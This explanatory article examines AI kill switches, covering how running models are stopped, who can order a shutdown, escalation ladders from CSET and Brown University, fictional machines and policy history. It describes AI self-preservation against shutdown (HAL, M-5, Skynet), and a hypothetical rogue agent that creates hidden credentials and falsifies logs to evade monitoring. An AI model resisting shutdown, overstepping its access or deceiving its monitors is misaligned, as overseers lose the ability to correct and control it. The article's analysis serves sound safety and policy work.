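# The off switch in AI fiction and the real power to shut AI models down

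## What has to stop when an AI model is switched off

An AI kill switch is any emergency method for stopping an artificial intelligence system. Stories about dangerous machines have made the idea familiar, usually as a plug or breaker that someone reaches in the last scene, and legislators in California and the US Congress have proposed laws that would require AI companies to have one. Both the stories and the proposals rest on what may be called the unplugging argument, that a dangerous AI is a manageable problem because people can always switch it off. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what a running model physically is and how many companies help run it.

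### The parts of a running model

A trained model is a file of weights, the numbers set during training, and it does nothing on its own. To run the model, someone loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), which then compute an answer to each input. Engineers call this inference, as opposed to training, when the chips are still adjusting the weights. Each running copy is called an instance. A popular model has many instances at once, and each instance of a large model usually occupies several chips because the model does not fit on one. This is why Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says there is "no single plug to pull".

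The chips sit in a data center, and a network connection carries requests in and answers out. For a chatbot, little else has to stop. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, with surrounding software, often called a harness, that lets it use tools such as a web browser or a command line and feeds the result of each action back to it. To work in other companies' systems, an agent needs accounts and credentials, as a human employee would. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* lists security tokens and API keys, the strings of characters by which one program identifies itself to another. These credentials work on machines that the model's developer does not own, and a program that an agent has started on such a machine can keep running after the model has stopped.

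### One request, from keyboard to substation

Suppose a user types a question to Claude, a model from the US company Anthropic. Anthropic is the developer because it trained the model, and here it is also the deployer because it runs the chat service. Its servers check the user's account and pass the question on. Where the question goes next varies, because Anthropic rents computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and since May 2026 also from Elon Musk's SpaceX. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports, based on the company's stock-market prospectus, that Anthropic spent years building an "orchestration layer", software that decides which work runs on which chips at which provider.

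At a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, for example, SpaceX's AI arm owns the chips and Anthropic uses them, having agreed in May 2026 to take the entire capacity, according to *Colossus 1*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centers. That capacity is more than 220,000 GPUs, with about 340 megawatts of power for the computing equipment. SpaceX is both the cloud provider, which rents out the computers, and the data-center operator, which keeps the building running. The last party is the utility, which supplies electricity through the site's own substations. It can tell how much power the building draws, but not which model is using it or for whom.

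Other arrangements divide the same roles among more companies. Forlini reported that under a plan named Anthropic Direct, outside partners will secure the land and power and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity from them. The user's question may also bypass Anthropic's servers. For example, an insurer, as the deployer, might build a claims assistant on Claude and buy access through Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from many developers. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that it keeps a dedicated deployment account for each developer's models and that the developers have no access to those accounts. Anthropic would presumably have to ask Amazon to stop the instances running there.

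### Five meanings of "off"

People who call for switching off an AI may mean any of several acts, which differ mainly in what remains afterward.

Pausing a training run stops the making of a new model. Developers save the half-trained weights at intervals, so they can resume from the last save. Finished models keep serving customers, so a pause would do nothing about a model already causing harm. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of it went on research and development, with less than a third estimated to have gone on serving customers. Not all research is training, but a pause in training could still idle a good part of a leading developer's hardware without users noticing.

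Ending inference is closer to what most people picture. The operator stops every instance of a model, and the model stops responding. The weights remain on disk, though, and whoever has them can start new instances. Stopping the model also doesn't undo emails it has already sent or affect programs that an agent launched elsewhere.

Cutting off a user is much narrower. The deployer closes an account, cancels a key or blocks an address, but the model keeps running for everyone else, including the same person under another name. Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells Agent Kill Switch, which, according to Axios, lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. An agent without credentials may still be running, but it can no longer get into the services those credentials opened. According to TechTarget, such a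 control has to sit outside the agent's own software so that the agent cannot disable it.

Disconnecting a machine can mean unplugging its network cable or its power cable. Without a network connection, a server can keep computing but cannot reach anyone. If it loses power, it stops and the contents of its chips' working memory vanish, but the copy of the weights on disk survives. Where one company controls the servers, disconnecting them may be enough. But engineers design large services to survive the loss of a machine. Oliver Sourbut writes in *Can't we just unplug it?* that software engineers consider having a single point of failure a devastating criticism of a design, and that they openly plan for someone pulling the power supply. When a machine goes down, a well-run service answers the next request from a different one.

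Deleting the weights is the only one of these acts meant to be permanent, and it works only if it reaches every copy, including backups and the copies held by cloud providers and by customers licensed to run the model privately. The training data and know-how remain, so the developer could train a similar model again at great expense. Any models that others have made by training the original further also remain. For an open-weight model, which anyone may download, nobody can delete every copy.

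### Being able to stop a model and being entitled to

Shutdown capability is the technical means to stop a model, while shutdown authority is the legal right to stop it or to order someone else to. In the AI industry, different parties often hold the two, whereas in fiction one hero usually has both or the question never comes up.

SpaceX can switch off the machines that Claude runs on in Memphis because it owns them, but its authority to do so is far less clear. When the two companies announced the deal, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that the press release contained no such clause and that it was unclear whether the contract did. SpaceX did tell investors that either side may end the agreement on 90 days' notice, as The Standard reported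 in *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. That is an ordinary commercial term and too slow for an emergency, and an immediate shutdown might breach the contract.

The US military provides the reverse case. Anthropic's usage policies forbid using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, so the company claims a say in how even the Pentagon uses the model. Yet in April 2026 its lawyers told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed Claude, Anthropic cannot see what the model is doing and has no kill switch of any kind, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). An Associated Press report in Newsday gave a narrower version of the claim, that Anthropic cannot manipulate Claude inside classified military networks. Anthropic had a reason to stress its lack of control, because it was fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain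 risk, and a supplier that cannot interfere looks less risky. The claim is still plausible, because a developer cannot reach a copy running on a closed network, whatever the terms of use.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) recounts that Anthropic, which carried out the order, could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced that July, treats the power to order a shutdown separately from the ability to carry one out. TechTarget reported that it would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do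 so in certain circumstances.

### Levels, owners and a ladder

Two recent attempts to map the ways of stopping an AI system address this division of labor. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts these methods by "intervention level", from the hardware and physical infrastructure underneath an AI system up to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch and can carry out a shutdown order. The term refers only to this capability, so an intervention owner need not be the developer or even own the technology.

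At every level, the available actions range from narrow to broad. On the network, an owner can block one internet address for a while or sever the links between many. In the infrastructure, an owner can disconnect one chip or an entire data center. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, filtering the criminal's address or restricting access to the model's programming interface may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped from its test environment without the deployer knowing may require several broad measures at once, and coordination among the owners who would carry them out. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that officials may have to find out several things before giving any order: where the incident originates, which remedy is least disruptive, who owns that remedy and how to reach them, and how anyone will verify that it worked. Finding the origin is much of the difficulty,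 because officials can't tell whom to call until they know where the agent is running.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), arranges similar measures in order of escalation. It covers loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI. It excludes misuse and ordinary breakdowns, where there is an owner whom the authorities can order to act. Each of the six steps has its own actors and its own reason for failing.

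| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary disconnection from the network; revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
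| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data-center operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled disconnection from the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, operators of shared data centers | Many private parties must each block a path, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

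Rung 6 is the shutdown people usually imagine. Colgan and colleagues put it last because it is the most costly and least precise, and they call it a weak backstop at best. It matters only once the rungs above have failed, which they say can happen in four ways. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act. The system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people in charge may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause all four failures by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise stop it, so multiplying four small probabilities would give false reassurance.

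Colgan and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how the rungs might fail together. A developer licenses its weights to a mid-sized firm, which trains them further into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data center. The license governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the resulting agent or its hardware, so rung 3 is unavailable from the start. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials under the firm's own billing account. Rung 2 fails because no complete list of the agent's access exists any longer. Meanwhile, the agent gives the firm falsified logs, so rung 1 shows nothing.

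This thought experiment gives little indication of how likely such a chain of events is, but the individual events are less speculative than the chain as a whole. Colgan and colleagues point to signs that agents in tests may be able to get around monitoring, and they write that agents have already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators. The license terms in the story are invented, but Anthropic's account of its position at the Pentagon is similar.

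The ladder's last column matters more than its order, which doesn't follow CSET's distinction between surgical and blunt actions. Cutting power to a single chip is a physical measure, yet it is far gentler than withdrawing a model from all its customers, which is rung 3. Someone facing a real incident would do better to choose a measure that reaches whatever is running than to move to the next rung.

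### The unplugging argument as five premises

Put this way, "we can always switch it off" turns out to be several claims at once. Spelled out, they are these:

1. People recognize the danger in time and judge that stopping is worth its cost.
2. Those who run the system can stop it.
3. If they will not, someone may lawfully make them.
4. Cutting the power works as a fallback.
5. Nothing keeps running or restarts elsewhere.

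Some of the premises matter only in certain cases. When an operator is both able and willing to stop its system, shutdown depends on premise 2, and premises 3 and 4 can be false without any harm. Premise 3 matters when the operator is able but unwilling. When the operator is willing but unable, shutdown depends on premise 4, because a court cannot order a company to use a switch it does not have. Premises 1 and 5 are needed in every case. If nobody decides to act, even the best switch goes unused, and if another copy is running in a different building, someone has switched off the wrong thing or only part of the right one.

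Sourbut's essay identifies much the same weak points by listing properties that make any system hard to unplug. A system that gains power too fast for anyone to react, or too quietly for anyone to see, would defeat premise 1. Dependence might also defeat it, because people whose livelihoods or comforts rest on a system will resist its removal, and it becomes unclear who the "we" in "we can unplug it" refers to. Defenses such as hacking, propaganda and legal protection threaten the three middle premises. Redundancy and the ability to spread count against premise 5. Sourbut holds that enough of any one of these properties alone can make a system very hard to unplug.

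How much the fifth premise matters depends on the size of the incident. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is probably trivial technically ("You literally unplug a cable") but that a global one is "almost impossible". He was speaking in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped their intended controls and broken into another company's systems, and he still thought local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

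## The off switch in films and novels

The best-known shutdown in fiction is a local one, and it works. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), an astronaut climbs into the memory room of HAL 9000, the computer that runs his spaceship, and disables its modules until it stops talking. In most other famous stories about dangerous machines, the switch fails, kills the person reaching for it, or turns out not to exist. These plots mostly contradict the unplugging argument, which makes it hard to blame the movies for it.

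### HAL's disconnection

HAL controls nearly everything aboard *Discovery*, which is carrying five men to Jupiter, three of them in hibernation. It reports that a part in the ship's antenna will fail within 72 hours. Dave Bowman, the commander, fetches the part and finds nothing wrong with it, and Mission Control radios that HAL's twin, a second 9000 computer on Earth, has found HAL in error. Bowman and his colleague Frank Poole then shut themselves in a soundproof pod to talk. In the dialogue that Filmsite's *2001* reproduces, they agree to put the part back and to disconnect HAL if it doesn't fail as predicted. Bowman expects disconnecting HAL to be "a bit tricky", because they would have to cut the computer's higher functions without disturbing the automatic systems that run the ship, then continue the mission under a computer on the ground. He adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has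 ever disconnected a 9000, and he isn't sure what HAL would think about it.

HAL cannot hear them, but it can see their lips through the pod's window. When Poole goes outside to refit the part, HAL takes control of his pod and sends him tumbling into space with a severed air line. While Bowman is out recovering the body, HAL turns off life support for the three sleeping men, then refuses to let Bowman back in. In the transcript on a University of Illinois course site, HAL explains that it knew the two men were planning to disconnect it and that it could not allow that to happen.

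The crew's plan was sensible by ordinary engineering standards, since they wanted one more piece of evidence before taking a drastic step that nobody had tried. But the test gave HAL a motive to act and the time to do it. If the two men had gone straight from the pod to the memory room, the four crew members HAL killed might have lived.

Bowman gets back in through the emergency airlock, without a helmet, and disables the memory modules one by one while HAL pleads with him, loses its faculties and finally sings a song it learned early in its training. An online essay also titled *2001* points out that this scene mirrors the earlier one in which HAL kills the hibernating crew members, with the roles of man and machine reversed. Nobody disputes Bowman's right to disconnect HAL, since he is the commander and the only crew member left alive. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, written alongside the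 film, Mission Control tells the crew to disconnect HAL, but the radio link fails before they hear the procedure.

Bowman removes the part of the system that makes decisions and leaves the rest running, exactly the kind of intervention the crew had discussed in the pod. This is not really unplugging, since he never touches the power supply. Cutting the power would endanger him because he depends on the ship to breathe.

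The film also includes a helpful copy of HAL on Earth, through which the crew learn of HAL's mistake. In a draft script quoted in Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick*, a second HAL talks to Bowman during the disconnection and tells him to ignore HAL's pleas because HAL has become "dangerously unreliable". In the sequel, *2010: The Year We Make Contact* (1984), HAL's designer travels to the abandoned ship and starts HAL up again.

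### Machines that defend the switch

*Answer* (1954), by the American writer Fredric Brown, tells the opposite story in barely a page. Engineers have linked the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one machine, and Dwar Ev throws the switch that completes the circuit. A colleague asks the machine whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies. Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning from a clear sky kills him and fuses the switch shut, leaving the machine permanently on.

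The ending has little force as an argument about real machines, because Brown saves the computer with a miracle. The set-up is more interesting. Brown's machine is spread over more sites than any other in fiction, so it is odd that a single switch within one man's reach would have disconnected them. Readers tend to remember that the switch failed and may not notice this oddity.

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which Joseph Sargent filmed as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the builders of a computer that controls the American nuclear arsenal deliberately give it no off switch. They seal Colossus inside the Rocky Mountains so that no enemy can disable it, and in the film it also has its own nuclear reactor. Soon after it starts, Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian and asks for a direct line to it. The two governments become alarmed at what the computers are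 exchanging and cut the line, which is the nearest thing they have to an off switch. Each computer responds by launching a missile at the other's country. The governments restore the link in time for Colossus to intercept one missile, but the other destroys a Soviet oil complex and the town beside it.

After that, people in the film try to disarm Colossus by stealth. Programmers try to overload it, and Colossus has them shot. Technicians slowly begin replacing the warheads' detonators with dummies during routine maintenance, but Colossus notices and sets off warheads in two silos. The leaders of both superpowers want the machine stopped and have full legal authority to stop it, but they gave up the ability to do so on the day they sealed the mountain. In Jones's sequels, someone finally immobilizes Colossus at the prompting of Martians, who needed the computer out of the way because they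 want half of the Earth's oxygen.

The *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" (1968) goes through more ways of switching off a machine than any of the other stories here. Starfleet installs an experimental computer, the M-5, on the starship *Enterprise* to see whether it can replace most of the crew. The chief engineer will not connect it to the engines until Captain Kirk gives a direct order. During the trial, M-5 attacks and destroys an unmanned ore freighter, and Kirk decides at once to end the test before somebody dies. From there, as Reactor's *The Ultimate Computer* recounts, everything the crew try goes wrong:

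- Kirk disengages M-5 from the bridge console, and nothing happens.
- The crew go to the engine room to turn it off at the source, where M-5 has put up a force field.
- Ensign Harper tries to disconnect it from the ship's power. M-5 vaporizes him and begins drawing directly on the warp engines.
- Two officers try to bypass its control of the helm, but M-5 reroutes the circuits as soon as they start.

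Harper tries to shut M-5 down by cutting its power, but M-5 ends up with a better supply than before. According to *Star Trek Re-Watch* (2010), the computer's inventor, Richard Daystrom, explains away Harper's death, saying he merely got in the way while M-5 was connecting to a new energy source to ensure its survival.

M-5 then fires on four other Federation ships during what should have been a war game and kills hundreds of people. Their commander, who assumes that Kirk is responsible, asks Starfleet for permission to destroy the *Enterprise*, and Starfleet agrees. This is one of the few places in these stories where someone in authority authorizes force against an operator who seems unwilling to stop. Destroying the ship would have stopped M-5 but killed everyone aboard. Kirk ends the crisis by arguing with M-5 until it admits that it has committed murder, contrary to its purpose of protecting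 life. M-5 shuts itself down, and the officers unplug it afterward.

Kirk's judgment is sound, but his colleagues have reason to doubt it. He has just learned that M-5 classified him as nonessential, and another officer has mocked him as "Captain Dunsel", academy slang for a part with no use. *Star Trek*, an online essay on the series, compares his worries with the fear of losing work to a computer in the 1957 comedy *Desk Set*. People whose jobs are threatened by a machine may be the first to notice its dangers, but their warnings may also be the easiest to dismiss.

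Skynet, the enemy in the *Terminator* films, is the clearest case of a failed attempt to pull the plug, though the attempt happens off screen. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a robot from the future describes it. The US military puts Skynet in charge of strategic defense on August 4, 1997. It learns quickly and becomes self-aware 25 days later, on August 29. "In a panic, they try to pull the plug," the robot says, and Skynet responds by launching missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. According to Filmsite's synopsis, by the time the system was self-aware, it was too late to disarm it.

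The heroes therefore try to stop Skynet from being built. According to EBSCO's *Terminator 2*, they persuade the engineer Miles Dyson to help destroy the technology on which Skynet will depend, a microprocessor and part of an arm left over from an earlier robot. The film makes the strong assumption that one company's laboratory holds everything needed to build Skynet and that nobody else will find another way to build it.

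HAL and Skynet both kill because people are trying to switch them off, and M-5 kills its first human victim during an attempt to switch it off. In all three stories, a failed shutdown makes matters much worse. This is a reason to prepare the attempt well and keep it secret, but also a reason for the people in charge to hesitate.

### No switch, or a ruinous one

*WarGames* (1983) begins with a surprise drill in which many US missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys. Engineers at NORAD, the North American air defense command, respond by replacing the officers in the silos with a computer called WOPR. A teenage hacker, David Lightman, connects to WOPR by telephone, mistakes it for a games company's computer and chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War. He soon hangs up, but that doesn't stop the program. WOPR keeps playing and shows the generals false signs of a Soviet attack.

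By the time NORAD understands this, WOPR is working out the launch codes for itself. "Just unplug the goddamn thing!" says the general in charge. The blog post *War Games* (Computational Complexity, 2023) quotes the reply that the computers in the silos would treat a shutdown as a sign that an enemy had destroyed NORAD, and would carry out their last instructions and launch. So nobody dares to unplug WOPR, although the plug is easy to reach. Engineers call such a design fail-deadly, the opposite of fail-safe. It makes some sense for a deterrent, because an enemy gains nothing by striking the command center first.

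The blogger replies that they should have unplugged the computers in the silos, "but that wouldn't have kept the movie going". A commenter objected that, according to the film, there are over a thousand missiles and no time to disarm them. The commenter's better remedy, drawn from the film's dialogue, was for the generals to lower the alert, because the system accepts a launch code only at DEFCON 1, the highest level. That would have left WOPR running but unable to do harm. In the film, Lightman and WOPR's creator instead have the computer play tic-tac-toe against itself until it learns that some games have no winner and gives up the attack.

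*Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) reverses the happy ending of the previous film. Destroying Dyson's work only delayed Skynet, because the military continued the project under Lieutenant General Robert Brewster. When a computer virus spreads through civilian and military networks, Brewster's superiors press him to use Skynet against it, and he gives the order. The virus is Skynet itself, so the people with the authority to stop Skynet have instead put it in control.

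The film then sets up a scene that viewers have learned to expect. The hero, John Connor, races to a base in the Sierra Nevada, where he expects to find Skynet's central computer and blow it up. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Terminator 3* describes the base as one built to withstand nuclear war. Connor finds only a fallout shelter with old radio equipment. "There was no system core," he says in the closing narration. Skynet was software running on ordinary machines in offices and dorm rooms all over the world, and nobody could shut it down.

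In *Transcendence* (2014), the machine is the uploaded mind of a dying scientist, Will Caster. His wife connects it to the internet before his opponents can destroy the hardware, and from then on it has copies everywhere. Government agents and a violent anti-technology group together prepare a virus that will kill it, but the machine has become part of the world's networks, so the virus will take those down too. Shellfire damages the power supply at Caster's desert headquarters, leaving him only enough energy to heal his wounded wife or upload the virus. He uploads the virus, and electricity and communications fail around the world. The shutdown is still incomplete. In the last scene, a friend finds that some of Caster's microscopic machines have survived in a garden, under copper mesh that shielded them from outside signals.

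The last two *Mission: Impossible* films, *Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), concern an AI called the Entity, which moves through the world's networks and can alter anything on them. US intelligence staff use typewriters to copy their records onto paper because they no longer trust anything digital. In the first film, the obstacle to destroying the Entity is mainly political. A key in two halves gives access to its original source code, and every government that knows of it wants the key so that it can control the Entity. Ethan Hunt, the agent who wants to destroy the Entity, has to work against his own superiors, who recognize the danger but care more about having the Entity as a weapon.

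The films then give the Entity an off switch, although a program that is everywhere shouldn't have one. Its source code is aboard a sunken Russian submarine, and Hunt dives for it. In the second film, the Entity is taking over the nuclear arsenals one country at a time and needs somewhere to survive the war it is planning. Hunt's team use the recovered code and a piece of malware to lure it into a bunker in South Africa and onto a single handheld storage drive, which a skilled pickpocket pulls out at exactly the right instant.

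### A safeguard fitted in advance

In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), people have planned in advance for shutting down AIs. AIs are common and useful, and an international agency called Turing keeps a register of them. If one begins to make itself smarter, Turing wipes it. One character says that every AI has "an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead".

Gibson also divides the AI's legal status, its hardware and the authority to shut it down among three parties. Wintermute, the AI at the center of the plot, has limited Swiss citizenship, the family company Tessier-Ashpool owns its mainframe and basic software, and Turing's agents have the power to destroy it. This arrangement is closer to the position of a real AI company than anything else in these stories.

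The safeguard still fails. Wintermute wants to merge with a second AI but cannot remove its own restraints, so it pays some people and blackmails others to remove them. Turing's agents find out and arrest Case, the hacker on the team, but Wintermute kills the agents using machines it controls in the orbital resort where they are holding him. Case then helps complete the merger. The merged AI spreads through the world's computer network, leaving Turing no single machine to wipe. The shutdown wiring may have worked, but Turing relied on people to notice in time and refuse to help, and Wintermute could manipulate them.

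### Does fiction promise an easy fix?

The table compares each story with the five premises of the unplugging argument: a timely decision to stop (1), operators who can carry it out (2), a legal way to compel them if they refuse (3), cutting the power (4) and nothing left running elsewhere (5). It leaves out premises that a story doesn't raise. Some entries are debatable, especially for premise 1, because people in most of these plots do recognize the danger, but late.

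| Work | Where the switch is | Premises that hold | Premises that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2001* | HAL's memory room | 2, 5 | 1 |
| "Answer" | Beside the control panel | 5 | 1, 2 |
| *Colossus* | Nowhere, by design | None | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| "The Ultimate Computer" | Bridge and engine room | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4 |
| *Terminator 2* | An unseen military site | 5, until the sequel | 1, 2, 4 |
| *WarGames* | NORAD, but using it launches the missiles | None | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
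| *Terminator 3* | Nowhere | None | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| *Transcendence* | A virus that the machine must accept | 1, at enormous cost | 2, 5 |
| *Mission: Impossible* (last two films) | A submarine, then a storage drive | 5, by the end | 1, 2, 3 |
| *Neuromancer* | Wired into every AI | 1, 3 | 2, 5 |

Premise 4, the literal pulling of the plug, holds in none of these works. *Transcendence* comes closest, since the damaged power supply forces Caster to choose, but the virus is still what stops him. Premise 2 holds only in *2001*. Anyone who took the stories as evidence would conclude that switching off a dangerous machine rarely works.

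Films and novels are poor evidence of whether a real off switch would fail. A thriller would end too early if someone noticed the problem in the first act and turned the computer off, so writers have to disable the switch whether or not a real one would fail. The blogger's joke about *WarGames* makes the same point. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this distortion "good-story bias", arguing that people's sense of which disasters are likely leans toward those that make good entertainment. The failures in these plots are useful evidence only where their causes would also apply outside the story. That rules out lightning from a clear sky, but not a deterrent that nobody can disable or an official who would rather keep a dangerous system than shut it down.

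Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how people imagine AI, offer an explanation for why the switch is so often missing. For *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. The hope that AI will give its owners power over others is paired with the fear of an uprising, and the hope of a life free of work with the fear of becoming obsolete. A hope turns into its paired fear when people lose control of the AI. *Colossus* and *WarGames* closely fit the first pairing, since their governments want a weapon that no enemy can turn off and end up unable to turn it off themselves. *2001* and "The Ultimate Computer" fit the second, since HAL and M-5 do the work of a crew, which makes them both useful and hard to remove.

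If these stories encourage the belief that someone can always switch the machine off, they probably do so through their settings. Nearly all of them put the machine in a definite place, such as a room, a mountain or a bunker. Even in *Neuromancer*, where the AIs work through a worldwide network, the last lock opens to a password spoken at one ornamental terminal in the owners' villa. *Terminator 3* is the exception, and its ending is a shock because the audience expects a core that can be blown up and there is none. Over two films, *Mission: Impossible* gives a location to a machine that had none at the start.

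The stories also tend to have one decisive moment, after which the machine is either off or in charge. Few show anyone switching a system off briefly to find a fault, shutting down the wrong copy, or arguing for weeks over whether the evidence is good enough. Bowman and Poole's test is a rare scene of ordinary deliberation, and HAL punishes them for it. Deciding to use the switch may be harder than reaching it, but a viewer could easily come away thinking the opposite.

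Ownership is simpler still. HAL, Colossus, M-5, WOPR and Skynet all belong to a government or to the organization running the mission, so the people trying to stop the machine are usually its owners or their employees. There is rarely a separate operator for the law to compel, which may be why premise 3 comes up in only three of the ten rows. None of these five machines has paying customers who would lose a service if it stopped, and none runs in a building rented from another company.

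## How officials took up the idea of pulling the plug

Outside fiction, the idea of cutting a thinking machine's power is almost as old as the computer. In May 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing gave a BBC radio talk called "Can Digital Computers Think?" Another speaker in the series remarked that one could count the world's working electronic computers on one hand. Turing said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. He added that even if people could keep such machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled as a species.

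Turing granted the power switch for the sake of argument, not as a recommended safeguard. His point was that human pride would suffer even with the switch. In another lecture from about the same time, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage and referred his audience to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), so fiction was part of the discussion from the start. The talk caused little alarm. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, puts the station's usual audience at about 90,000 and could find only one review. The reviewer disliked the notion of a thinking machine because he thought it a misuse of words, not because it frightened him.

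Sixty-five years later, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated Turing's aside as an engineering problem. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a person can press a robot's off switch, but the robot can disable the switch first. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by leaving the switch alone, but one that is unsure may do better to wait for the person to decide. Suppose the robot estimates that a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the person. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 5, provided the person lets a good plan go ahead and switches the robot off before a bad one. The result depends on the person judging the plan better than the robot does. Turing's "strategic moments" have the same weakness, because somebody has to recognize them.

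### A president's joke and a Foreign Office question

In the autumn of 2016, Barack Obama guest-edited an issue of WIRED. According to MIT News, he discussed AI for the issue at the White House with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, and the magazine's editor, Scott Dadich, moderated. In the best-remembered line, Obama said that somebody has to stay close to the power cord and, at the first sign of trouble, "yank that electricity out of the wall, man." steve.blog's *President Obama in the current WIRED sounds like our patron saint* (2016) reproduces the line and marks a laugh in the middle.

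The joke relies on two premises of the unplugging argument, that someone will see the danger coming and that cutting the power will end it. Obama had a film in mind during the conversation. Dice's *Obama Talks Artificial Intelligence, Jobs* (2016) quotes him on computers that decide people are not very useful and either drug them or put them in "the Matrix". His science advisers thought this was still "a reasonably long way away". He was more worried about jobs. He also wanted the government to spend more on AI research, and he compared the amount it spent, probably less than $1 billion a year, with the $80 billion that an effort on the scale of the moon landings would cost.

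In 2023, staff at the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office invited the researcher Oliver Sourbut to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI. One of their main questions was whether they could just unplug a system that became too dangerous. Sourbut gives his answer in *Can't we just unplug it?*

Sourbut talked mostly about what makes any system hard to stop, whether or not it resists. He went through six properties, including speed, redundancy and other people's dependence on the system. His comparisons included institutions that are too big to fail, wildfires and invasive species, which an official can understand without knowing how a neural network works. A specialist would tend to talk instead about motives, because an AI pursuing a task will often do better at it if nobody can interrupt, which gives it a reason to resist.

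He had few remedies. Faster ways of shutting down data centers would help only a little against a system that gained power quickly, and he did not know what to do about redundancy. He thought licensing and monitoring computing power would probably come too late once a self-copying system was loose. His main advice was to avoid building systems that nobody can unplug. He expected dependence to be the first of the six properties to cause trouble, partly because people might come to regard AI systems as friends or partners and object to switching them off. By his account, the officials were receptive and worked out parts of the answer themselves.

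In April 2026 a Fox Business interviewer asked Donald Trump whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch, and Trump replied that "there should be". The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that opposes building highly superhuman AI, responded the next day with *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). In it, the institute's head, Anthony Aguirre, called Trump "exactly right" and asked for controls inside AI chips, similar to those that let someone shut down an iPhone remotely. Axios later quoted Trump's description of the device: "We'll have a little gear. Boom." Although Trump and Aguirre agreed on the name, it is far from clear that they meant the same thing.

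### Two films at Camp David

US presidents Ronald Reagan and Joe Biden each watched a film about a dangerous computer at Camp David, the presidential retreat, and later signed a directive on a related subject. The film's influence is much easier to establish for Reagan than for Biden.

Reagan saw *WarGames* on June 4, 1983, according to TWZ's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. At a White House meeting a few days later, he retold the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether somebody could really break into the government's most sensitive computers. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) quotes the answer Vessey gave a week later: "the problem is much worse than you think." On September 17, 1984, according to a Smarter MSP article, Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 145, a classified policy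 on telecommunications and computer security.

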